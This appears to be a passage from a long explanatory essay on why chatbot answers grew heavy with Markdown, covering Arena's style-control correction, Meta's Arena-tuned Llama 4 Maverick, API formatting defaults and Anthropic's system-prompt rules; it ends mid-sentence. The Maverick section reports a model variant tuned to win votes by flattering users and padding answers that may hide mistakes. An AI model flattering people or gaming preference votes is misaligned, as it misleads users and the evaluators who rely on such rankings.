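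One reason may be that more capable models tend to format more, so removing the effect of formatting also removes some information about ability. The comparison covers too few models to show that the correction does harm, but it makes the corrected ranking hard to defend as the true order of ability.

The choice of correction can greatly change a model's rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on its version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. These were the most striking changes, but they couldn't be tested because neither model was in the index of benchmarks.

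A randomized experiment would be much more informative. Arena could show some users an answer with its Markdown and others the same answer without it, then compare the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026.

### Surge AI's criticism

In January 2026 Surge AI, which sells data work by human experts, attacked Arena's whole approach. It said Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward long answers, bold headers, bullet points and emojis, even when the content is false. Its staff had reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

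One of Surge's examples is a question about cake pans. The voter chose an answer that said a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. Surge says the voter chose it because it looked more confident.

Such mistakes certainly happen, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it would mean that votes contain no information about quality, because two people who each picked an answer by tossing a coin would disagree half the time. That is hard to reconcile with Compar:IA, which also relies on volunteers and whose uncorrected ranking correlates fairly strongly with independent benchmarks. Surge may have reviewed unusually close or difficult comparisons, and in many chats neither answer is objectively right.

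In the regressions, length is clearly associated with winning, bold text and lists are associated with it less strongly and less consistently, and emojis have almost no association. In Liu (2026), the 11 style features together ranked a winning answer above a losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 58.5% between models of similar strength. This suggests that style could affect the order of closely ranked models, but it is too weak to justify Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

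There is some evidence of careless voting. Huang and colleagues discarded 23% of the votes in their first round and 9% in the second, mainly because they failed checks on whether the voter had had time to read both answers. Voters nearly always passed a separate test in which one answer was off-topic. Some of these voters were conference visitors, so Arena's public may be less attentive, but most of the votes were evidently not hasty guesses.

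More demanding instructions may reduce raters' preference for longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, raters followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won 51% of the time, compared with 72% of decisive votes in RSI Arena. But the role-playing answers were short and typically differed in length by only a few tokens, so raters had little extra length to reward.

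Surge has a commercial interest in the argument, because doubts about volunteers make paid experts more attractive. A commenter pointed this out on the forum Hacker News, where jumploops had shared the post as *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Arena has a commercial interest too, because its business depends on people trusting the votes. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, it sells AI companies evaluations that use the same voting and ranking system as the public leaderboard.

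Arena doesn't appear to have replied to Surge directly. Surge had dismissed corrections like style control as an attempt to repair bad data, and had wrongly said that the site had no quality control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such a filter can catch someone who votes at random, but not someone who sincerely prefers the more impressive-looking answer.

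The blogger Sean Goedecke offers a more charitable explanation of such votes. People may really prefer elaborate answers when comparing two of them, but choose differently when they need to fix a program. If so, more careful voting wouldn't solve the problem, because comparing answers would itself lead people to favor formatting.

### Style control in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LLM Reference's separate listing, *Chatbot Arena*, still labels it the default for the ranking of October 28, 2026. Users can also see the uncorrected ranking. Scale AI applies a similar correction on its own leaderboard.

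Arena doesn't use the correction on every leaderboard. In August 2025 it returned its web-search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula because style had different effects there, and the changelog to October 2026 records no switch back. In May 2026 it extended the same statistical method to two other biases by adding a term for each to the regression. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

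Newer weights for length and Markdown are hard to find. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes them as fairly stable in 2025 but plots them without listing the values. In October 2026 Huang and colleagues were still comparing their results with the 2024 figures. Arena has published its leaderboard code (*Arena-Rank*) and 140,000 conversations from 2025 with their style counts, so outsiders can estimate the weights for that period.

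Making the correction the default gives developers less to gain from adding lists, because the main ranking then subtracts the lists' average effect. Offering it as an option doesn't seem to have stopped the growth in formatting. The option was available from August 2024, but the average number of bold phrases per answer in Caoui's data nearly tripled between that summer and the following spring and summer. The new default also can't explain OpenAI's first move to reduce formatting. The company announced less Markdown and fewer emojis in March 2025, about two months before Arena changed its main ranking.

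## Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, about a month before Arena made style control its default, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, enough for second place. But the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

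*Llama 4* (2025), a post on Lambert's blog Interconnects, reports that many users found Maverick's behavior on Arena drastically different from its behavior elsewhere, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Meta had disclosed in fine print that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality", according to a Verge report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Two days after the release, Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, which Willison quotes, they published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, promised to add the downloadable version and said they were updating their policies. The downloadable version was in 32nd place on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). FastML's *Llama 4 smells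 bad* points out that it ranked just ahead of GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller and older model.

In a statement to TechCrunch, carried by AI News, Meta said the experimental version "also performs well on LM Arena", which makes the high rank sound like a by-product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, saying it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all" (Willison posted the remarks on May 1).

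This is strong evidence that benchmark incentives can shape a model, though Zuckerberg didn't say which traits the team had tuned. It is weaker evidence that Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

### How the experimental version wrote

The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers in the published records as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained angrily that nearly every answer opened by praising the question, and that simple questions often drew a thousand words or more, with emojis, numbered lists, bold text and jokes. The commenter speculated that length helped the model hide mistakes, because a voter is more likely to miss a wrong sum in the middle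 of a long answer than in the first line.

One prompt that critics shared was "what time is it?", which a model without a clock can answer in a sentence. Surge AI reports that the experimental Maverick responded with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. A later version of Surge AI's post adds that the model flattered the user at length. FastML mentions an answer that used family reunions to explain attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another.

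Interconnects calls the Arena version's character "juvenile" and says that the downloadable version, as run on other services, had "a reasonable tone". This makes it fairly certain that the two versions differed in tone, but it doesn't show how many more headings or emojis the Arena version used. None of these critics published counts, and they picked striking examples.

The published votes include no direct comparison of the two versions, because Arena hadn't yet added the downloadable one. But anyone could put the same prompts to the downloadable model and count words, headings, list items and emojis in both sets of answers. That would document the difference much better than a few screenshots.

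### Why the drop in rank doesn't measure the effect of formatting

Goedecke takes the fall from second to 32nd as a sign that users might prefer long, emoji-filled answers. But Meta changed many things at once. The experimental version may have won votes because it flattered users or gave more complete answers, and its formatting could have contributed a little or a lot.

Style control partly tests whether length and Markdown explain the gap between the two versions. With this correction applied, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, with 1,307 points. The 110-point difference from its original score doesn't measure the effect of style, because the correction re-estimates every model's score. But if length and Markdown explained most of the gap, the experimental version should have fallen much closer to 32nd, so something else was probably responsible for a good part of it.

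The correction could also have been too small, because it applies one average weight to every model, and an assistant that writes a thousand words about the time of day is far from average. The downloadable version's corrected rank would matter too, since it might have risen once style no longer raised its rivals' scores.

Emojis are the least likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that they had near-zero weight. Willison noted that the GPT-4o update of March 27, which reduced emojis, reached second place on Arena the same day. Nine days later, Meta advertised a score good enough for second place from a model known for using emojis constantly.

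Technical faults may also have lowered the downloadable version's rank. Early users reported uneven quality, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed on services that had not yet set up the new models properly. It's unclear whether these setup problems affected the votes on Arena. The Decoder points out that the score differences between models were often marginal, so a drop of 30 places can overstate the difference in quality.

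Running the kind of randomized trial LMSYS proposed in 2024 on the experimental version's answers would be a fairer test of formatting. A second trial could keep the formatting and remove the praise and jokes.

### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also select a style without training a model for it, by choosing among finished models. Arena lets companies test candidate models under anonymous names before release. A company that keeps the candidate with the most votes also keeps whatever style helped it win, even if the candidates differed in style by accident.

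In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private models in Arena battles they collected between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so their count doesn't show how the 27 differed or whether Meta picked the experimental Maverick from among them.

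Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of these models to users less often than competing models.

Their statistical argument is simple. Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high, even if the models are identical:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

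Here $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated score of candidate $k$ and $N$ is the number of candidates. To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

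Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise. This is right, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because a company that can choose to publish only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, though their intervals also overlap slightly.

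The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their detailed account. These figures can't both be right, because testing more variants should increase the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's objections, says the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen. The current text of Singh and colleagues' paper instead describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, so the larger figure may be left over from an earlier version.

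Arena simulated testing with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so Arena's result implies a standard deviation of only 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Arena's simulation covers only luck, while real candidates can also differ in quality and style. The important number is how much they usually differ, and only the companies and Arena have the scores to calculate it.

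Arena also said that the gain disappears as new users vote. That is true of luck, but an advantage from style lasts as long as voters keep rewarding that style. Suppose the differences between candidates come from content, style and luck, with standard deviations of $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ points. If the three are independent and follow bell curves, the winner's expected advantage from style is

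$$m_N \times \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $m_N$ is the average height of the best of $N$ draws, in standard deviations. For 27 candidates it is about 2. With standard deviations of 15 points for content and 10 each for style and luck, the winner would score about 41 points above the average candidate. Roughly 22 of those points would come from content and a little under 10 each from style and luck. New votes would remove the part due to luck, and the company would release a model with better content and a more vote-winning style.

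In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if early testing lets companies fit their models to what huge numbers of people like. That defense is reasonable if the style that wins a single comparison is one people still like after weeks of daily use.

Private testing also gives companies data. With one variant on the site, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts, and with three they collected 19.4%. They then fine-tuned models on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that the result was not direct evidence about human votes, because a language model judges ArenaHard. Some model judges strongly favor bold text, so the improvement could be partly due to style.

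Other companies also tested models this way. OpenAI had put an anonymous "gpt2-chatbot" on Arena in April 2024, and that November Google and OpenAI took first place from each other twice in a week. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed two leading models in seven days, so it had probably been testing several at once. Surge AI, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Surge is a hostile source on this subject, and the memo doesn't show that OpenAI used formatting to raise its ranking.

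### The rules since April 2025

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, now rules out what Meta did. A company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and make it available within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

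Arena now labels scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. In its 2025 reply, it had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel. The broader rule should remove most of the advantage from a lucky score.

Companies can still select variants for their style. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three. The current rules allow all companies to test multiple variants, as far as Arena's capacity permits, and to withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena shares the results with the company privately. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

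Companies may also choose the system prompt for a public model on Arena, and the rules don't require them to use the same prompt in their own apps. A company could therefore tell its model to use more headings in its Arena answers than its customers normally see.

The requirement to release the same model that competes on the leaderboard could spread a vote-winning style further. In 2025, Meta could collect votes with the chatty version of Maverick and give developers the calmer one. Today it would have to release the chatty version to keep that version's rank, so users would also get answers with emojis.

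## The same model in an app, an API, a terminal and a voice call

Meta gave Arena's voters one version of Maverick and people who downloaded the model another. A single model can also need two styles, because its text looks different depending on the software that displays it. A table is easy to read in ChatGPT's app, but a program that shows raw characters clutters it with vertical bars and hyphens. If rendering explains the growth in formatting, we would expect developers to allow plenty of it where the screen displays it and limit it elsewhere.

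Suppose a share $s$ of the places where a model's answers appear can render Markdown. Formatting brings a benefit $g$ in those places and does harm $c$ in all the others. Formatting by default is then worthwhile only if

$$s\,g > (1-s)\,c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If raw symbols annoy readers four times as much as rendered formatting pleases them, Markdown is a good default only when more than 80% of the places where the text appears render it. A company's own app always renders it, so even a tiny benefit is enough to justify using it. The choice is much harder in an API, where the text may end up in an email, a database or a phone call, and the model often has no information about which.

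Companies seldom announced when their chat apps began to render Markdown, so the dates are hard to establish. Before ChatGPT, people tried GPT-3 on a web page that showed plain text. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were posting screenshots with code in separate boxes, so the app rendered at least Markdown code blocks almost from the start.

### What OpenAI's models do by default in the API

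According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, the company's o-series reasoning models from o1-2024-12-17 onward avoid Markdown in the API by default. Developers can turn it back on by including the words "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message, these models' equivalent of a system prompt.

The change surprised developers who had swapped one model for another. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O1 API doesn't separate code blocks with three backticks*, one of them reported that o1 no longer put the usual backticks around code. An app can use those marks to find where the code begins and ends, even if no reader sees them.

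Willison's *OpenAI reasoning models* describes the same default in a command-line tool. When Willison asked o3-mini to write a README, the introductory page of a software project, the lists used "•" characters instead of Markdown bullets, which looked like a bug. The same request produced proper Markdown, including bold text, after Willison added "Formatting re-enabled" to the instructions.

The model had stopped writing Markdown but was still writing lists. It marked the items with "•", which displays correctly almost anywhere but isn't Markdown syntax, so a researcher who counted only Markdown symbols would have missed the answer's many list items. Plain text was also a poor choice for this task, even though the answer appeared in a terminal, because a README is usually a Markdown file that GitHub renders for the project's visitors.

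Answers without Markdown can also look bad. In the forum post *O3-mini emitting undocumented format markdown alternative, bad in Playground*, a user complained that OpenAI's own page for testing models didn't properly display the format o3-mini used instead of Markdown.

Nikunj Handa of OpenAI agreed with Willison that the default was "weird" and called it "a temporary thing we had to do" for the existing o-series models. Handa didn't explain why, so this default is only modest evidence for the rendering explanation. The default may have depended more on how OpenAI trained those models than on where their answers appeared. On the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, a developer reported in *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* that both models still produced flat text even with the special phrase in place.

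For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI did give a reason. Its prompting guide, quoted in the forum post *FYI*, says that GPT-5 doesn't use Markdown in the API by default, to "preserve maximum compatibility" with apps that may not render it. This is the best direct evidence for the rendering explanation, because OpenAI held back formatting the model could produce in the one channel where it couldn't know how the text would be displayed.

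Developers whose apps did render Markdown now had the opposite problem. In the thread *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, one found it awkward to repeat the request for Markdown every three to five messages, and another wanted "dependable rich Markdown formatting". A forum thread can't show how common this was, since developers happy with plain text had no reason to post.

OpenAI's advice kept changing after that. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a sample instruction to avoid long narrative paragraphs and "prefer compact bullets and short sections". Four months later, a sample in *Using GPT-5.5* made plain paragraphs the default and reserved headings, bold text and bullets for answers that needed them. Both samples are optional text for developers to add, so they don't show how the models write without instructions. The GPT-5.2 sample was also mainly meant to keep answers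 short.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra by default "tends to use lists, tables and Markdown to make responses scannable", and that developers who want prose should ask for it. OpenAI's guide to the next version, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes more concise and direct writing but gives no rule about Markdown.

| Model in the API | Default | How a developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| o-series, from December 2024 | Avoids Markdown | Puts "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line |
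| GPT-5, August 2025 | No Markdown in final answers | Asks for Markdown, repeatedly in long chats |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Concise and direct, with no stated rule on Markdown | Describes the format wanted |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tends to use lists, tables and Markdown | Asks for paragraphs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More concise, with no stated rule on Markdown | Describes the style wanted |

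The default in the API reversed between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The rendering explanation could account for this if many more developers' apps rendered Markdown by 2026, which would raise $s$ in the formula above. But the reason in the GPT-6 guide is that formatted answers are easy to scan, and its advice on writing style doesn't mention compatibility. "Tends to" also sounds more like a description of a habit left by training than a rule OpenAI set on purpose.

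The API defaults may explain some puzzling results from outside tests, such as o3's rise on Scale AI's leaderboard after the correction for Markdown. If Scale used o3 through the API without the special phrase, its plain-text default probably lost o3 votes in an app that could display Markdown. In Freeburg's essay test, which also used the API, GPT-4.1 formatted heavily and GPT-5.4 not at all. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.2 guide that its earlier GPT-5 advice largely still applied, so GPT-5.4 may have had the same plain-text default. In that case, the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 is poor evidence of what people saw in ChatGPT.

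### One answer on four surfaces

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. In an app that renders Markdown, a small table works well:

| Yolk | Minutes in boiling water |
|---|---|
| Soft | 6 |
| Jammy | 8 |
| Firm | 11 |

A terminal that shows raw characters would display the same table like this:

    | Yolk | Minutes in boiling water |
    |---|---|
    | Soft | 6 |
    | Jammy | 8 |
    | Firm | 11 |

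It's still readable, but only because it is so small. With longer entries the columns would stop lining up. For a terminal the model could do better with spaces, since every character there has the same width:

    Soft     6 min
    Jammy    8 min
    Firm    11 min

In a text message, where a phone may use a font with letters of different widths, the spaces wouldn't line up either. One line is enough:

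> Soft 6 min, jammy 8, firm 11. Start timing when the eggs go into the boiling water.

And in a voice call:

> Eggs have a soft yolk after six minutes in boiling water, a jammy one after eight, and a firm one after eleven.

The spoken version puts the instruction first because a listener can't glance back at it. A listener can easily remember three times but would struggle to follow a table of twelve phone-plan features read aloud, so the assistant would do better to ask what the caller cares about and recommend one plan.

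Markdown can do more harm in some voice products than in others. In some, a text model writes the answer and a second program reads it aloud. That program may pronounce the asterisks, or drop them and run a heading into the next sentence. OpenAI also offers models that produce speech directly, such as GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to May 2026. These models have no symbols to pronounce, but they can still recite a list too long to remember.

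One reply may have to work both aloud and on screen. Since September 2026, people talking to ChatGPT have been able to follow written responses in the chat during the call, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A table could help a caller who is looking at the screen but be useless to one who is driving.

Messaging apps make formatting harder because their notations differ. WhatsApp and Slack, for example, mark bold with one asterisk on each side of a word, where standard Markdown uses two. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, through iMessage or RCS. A dot has the same memory in a text thread as in ChatGPT's app, so the same agent now writes for two very different displays. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it adapts the formatting. Developers usually write separate instructions for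 each channel, as xAI does for Grok's replies on X.

### Answers with charts, buttons and forms

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets GPT-6 build visual and interactive elements into its answers in ChatGPT. The release notes list diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, calculators, bill splitters and games among the examples. *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Stop Looking Like a Chatbot* (Dellinger, 2026) describes two of the company's demonstrations: a diagram of a seven-speed bicycle with a button for each part, and a plan for a lamb roast that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. The model assembles these elements from a library of components that OpenAI trained it to use.

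OpenAI hasn't given a precise rule for when interactive answers appear. The model chooses the format automatically and keeps to text "when that works best", which the company says includes simpler questions. Users can also ask for an interactive answer at any time. Aarush Selvan, an OpenAI product manager, explained the feature at a press briefing by saying that for everyday tasks like planning a trip, "the most helpful answers aren't just text" (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*).

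The feature depends on the model as well as the screen. In the Chat tab, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support it, but the Pro reasoning option, which uses GPT-6 Astra, doesn't. A subscriber who switches to Pro therefore loses the buttons, even in the same window.

There seem to be no published figures on how often ChatGPT builds these elements or whether people use them. Dellinger warned on launch day that they could use up tokens faster and give the model new ways to make mistakes. The second worry is reasonable, because an error in the formula behind the lamb recipe could make the quantities wrong for every number of guests, and a working button may make them look more trustworthy than a sentence would. Both warnings are predictions, though, and not evidence of complaints.

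Intelligent UI can replace text formatting or continue its growth, depending on what the user asks. A recipe that recalculates itself does something no list can do, and may make several headings and bullets unnecessary. Answering a question about one bicycle part with a set of tappable cards would be formatting inflation in a new form. Counts of Markdown symbols would not reflect this, because they would fall whenever a card replaced a list.

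OpenAI's earlier statements suggest that some of the growth is continuing. Simo, an OpenAI executive, described ChatGPT in *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences* as moving toward "a fully generative UI", and wanted visual answers even for converting measurements and checking sports scores. In February 2026 OpenAI announced such visuals and called ChatGPT's responses "more visual and easier to scan", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT With Top Stories & More Visual Knowledge Panels* (2026). The GPT-6 guide gives a very similar reason for using Markdown. A sentence is enough to convert two cups to milliliters, but a small converter helps someone who has six more ingredients to convert.

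### More formatting on the same screen

Whether an interface renders Markdown clearly affects whether a model should format its answers at all, but it can't by itself explain why formatting changed in apps that rendered Markdown all along. Chatbot Arena displayed Markdown in both of the periods that Caoui compared, yet the average number of bold phrases per answer nearly tripled. ChatGPT's app rendered Markdown throughout early 2025, while OpenAI announced more emojis in January, then fewer emojis and fewer layers of Markdown in March.

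Rendering is an even weaker explanation for the increase in emojis over the same period, because emojis display without a program that turns asterisks into bold text.

A constant cause can still have a growing effect if it acts through training, because raters also judge answers on a screen. Suppose the raters in the earlier example saw rendered text, and their 55% preference for formatted answers raised the share of such answers from 20% to 65%. If they had seen raw symbols instead and chosen the formatted version only 45% of the time, the same training would have cut the share from 20% to about 3%. Repeated rounds would widen the gap, even though the display stayed the same in each case.

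I see no errors in the arithmetic, but it makes rendering a condition for the growth, and raters' preferences and repeated training the causes.

 

Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, one seeing rendered Markdown and the other seeing the raw symbols, and then training a model on each group's choices. If the two models used formatting about equally often, the display would matter much less than the example suggests. A large gap would mean developers could reduce formatting by changing what raters see, without changing the users' app.

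## System prompts that tell a model how to format

A developer can also change a model's formatting without retraining it, by adding a few sentences to its system prompt. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published the prompts for its own chat apps since August 2024. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that every prompt in the first batch was dated July 12, 2024. Anthropic has kept the old versions online, so outsiders can follow more than two years of its formatting rules. In most of these rules, Anthropic asks for fewer headings and bullets, though the prompts would be an obvious place to ask for more if it wanted answers full of them.

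### Anthropic's rules for Claude, 2024 to 2026

The table summarizes the formatting rules in eight of the prompts. Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable are tiers of Claude, from least to most capable.

| Prompt | Lists | Bold text and headings | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| October 22, 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | Indent nested items consistently | Mark them consistently | No rule |
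| November 22, 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | None unless the user asks | Mark them consistently | No rule |
| October 15, 2025, Haiku 4.5 | None in casual talk, reports or explanations unless the user asks | Only as much as clarity requires | Only if the user asks or has just used one |
| April 16, 2026, Opus 4.7 | Much the same, and none in refusals | Only as much as clarity requires | Only if the user asks or has just used one |
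| July 24, 2026, Opus 5 | When the user asks or they help with clarity | No rule | No rule |
| September 1, 2026, Fable 5.1 | As for Opus 5, but none in refusals or in friendly or emotional chats | Only as much as clarity requires, and none in friendly or emotional chats | No rule |
| November 9, 2026, Opus 5 | As in July | No rule | No rule |

According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the only formatting instruction for Sonnet 3.5 in July 2024 was to use Markdown for code. In October, Anthropic added that Claude "uses Markdown formatting", with a blank line around each heading and two spaces before each nested bullet. Some programs fail to recognize a heading or a nested list when the spacing is wrong. The October rules set no limit on how much Markdown Claude should write.

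A month later Anthropic told Claude not to write bullets or numbered lists unless the user asked for a list. Claude was to put the items in a sentence instead, as in "some things include: x, y, and z". Any bullets had to be at least a sentence or two long. Anthropic left the October instructions in place, so the prompt contained both the ban on unrequested lists and directions for indenting nested bullets.

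The model hadn't changed between the two prompts, so Anthropic was probably reacting to answers it had seen since October. The October prompt may have caused some of the lists. It described headings, bold text and nested bullets at length, and Anthropic now warns developers that a prompt's style can affect the style of the answers. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have compared Sonnet 3.5's answers under the two prompts.

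(The entry for Haiku 3.5, dated October 22, 2024, also bans lists. But part of that entry names Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, so Anthropic must have edited it later and the date is a poor guide to when the ban began.)

In its system prompt for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic ruled out lists in small talk, emotional conversations and advice, and asked Claude to avoid them elsewhere. By October 2025, the ban explicitly covered reports, documents and explanations. The Haiku 4.5 prompt from that month, in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, also restricted bold text, headings and emojis. Claude could use emojis only if the user asked for them or had used one in the message just before, and even then only sparingly.

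The April 2026 rules for Opus 4.7 were longer and not entirely consistent. One paragraph ruled out lists in explanations unless the user asked for one, while another allowed them whenever an answer had several parts and a list was "essential" to express them clearly. A list explaining twelve phone-plan features could easily satisfy the second rule but break the first if the user hadn't asked for a list. Anthropic also told Claude not to use bullets when declining a request, because "additional care and attention can help soften the blow".

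Anthropic kept these restrictions in a shorter form for Fable 5 in June, then dropped nearly all of them for Opus 5 in July. The single sentence on lists in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) no longer requires them to be essential, and allows them when a user asks or when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity". Anthropic also removed the rule about emojis from the instructions on tone and formatting.

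Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the same permission with more exceptions. Claude should use no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional. A heading might put off a person whose dog has just died, even if the advice below it is good.

The published prompts are incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt doesn't mention. The model described rules for the tool and attributed them to blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but these blocks may contain formatting rules too.

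### How an instruction changes an answer

A model calculates the probability of each possible answer from its trained weights and from the text it has been given. If $x$ is the user's message, $s$ the system prompt and $\theta$ the weights, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

Retraining changes $\theta$, while a new instruction changes only $s$. Without the instruction, the model goes back to whatever formatting its training made likely.

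How well a formatting instruction works therefore depends on how strong the trained habit is. In the earlier example, 65% of answers were formatted after one round of training and 99% after three. If an instruction to write in prose divided the odds of a formatted answer by 50, it would cut the share from 65% to about 4% after one round, but only from 99% to about two-thirds after three.

The example shows why an instruction that works well on one model can fail on another with a stronger tendency to format. Real instructions may not divide the odds by a constant, though, and training can also make a model better at following them.

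An instruction also works only where the developer includes it. Anthropic notes that its published prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, so a programmer who uses Opus 4.7 through the API gets none of the April rules without adding them.

Instructions can have less effect as a conversation gets longer. In the 2025 prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and might receive reminders. Anthropic adds these to the end of the user's message, close to where the answer begins. The reminders were still part of the Opus 5 prompt in November 2026, so the company evidently considered them useful.

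One likely reason a system prompt's formatting rule weakens is that the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Suppose a user asks Claude for a packing list and, ten minutes later, whether to feel nervous about the trip. The list is still in the conversation when Claude answers the second question, and it may make another list more likely, much as the style of a prompt can. This could reduce the effect of a rule given at the start.

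If a model follows a rule against lists in 95% of its answers, and each answer is independent, a conversation with 20 answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one unwanted list. If instead one list makes the next more likely, lists will appear in more than 5% of the later answers.

### Whether models follow formatting rules

Anthropic publishes its system prompts without figures on how often Claude follows them. In Freeburg's essay test, nearly every model wrote plain prose when asked to, but some, including GPT-5.4, had used no formatting even without the request. Each essay was also a single answer to a new request, so the test didn't measure whether models keep complying in later answers.

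The forum complaint about having to keep asking GPT-5 for Markdown suggests that a model can gradually stop following formatting instructions, and that this also affects developers who want more formatting. But it's an anecdote about one model and doesn't show how often this happens.

Researchers could run a better test through the API by giving Opus 4.7 the same everyday questions with and without the April formatting rules, then counting the headings, bold phrases and list items in its answers. Since Anthropic doesn't apply its app prompt to the API, the answers without the rules would show the trained habit. Asking some of the questions at the start of a conversation and others after 20 messages would show whether the effect fades. A fall from 60% of answers with a list to 10% would be obvious from a few dozen answers in each group, but a small loss of compliance over a conversation would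 take many more to detect.

The newest rules would be much harder to test by counting. An unrequested bullet in a report clearly broke the October 2025 rule, but readers would have to judge for each answer whether a list helped with clarity.

A model can also follow a rule against bullets and keep the problem that the rule was meant to solve. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". Their paragraphs, by this account, are short points packed closely together. A version of the earlier example about the closed bridge might read:

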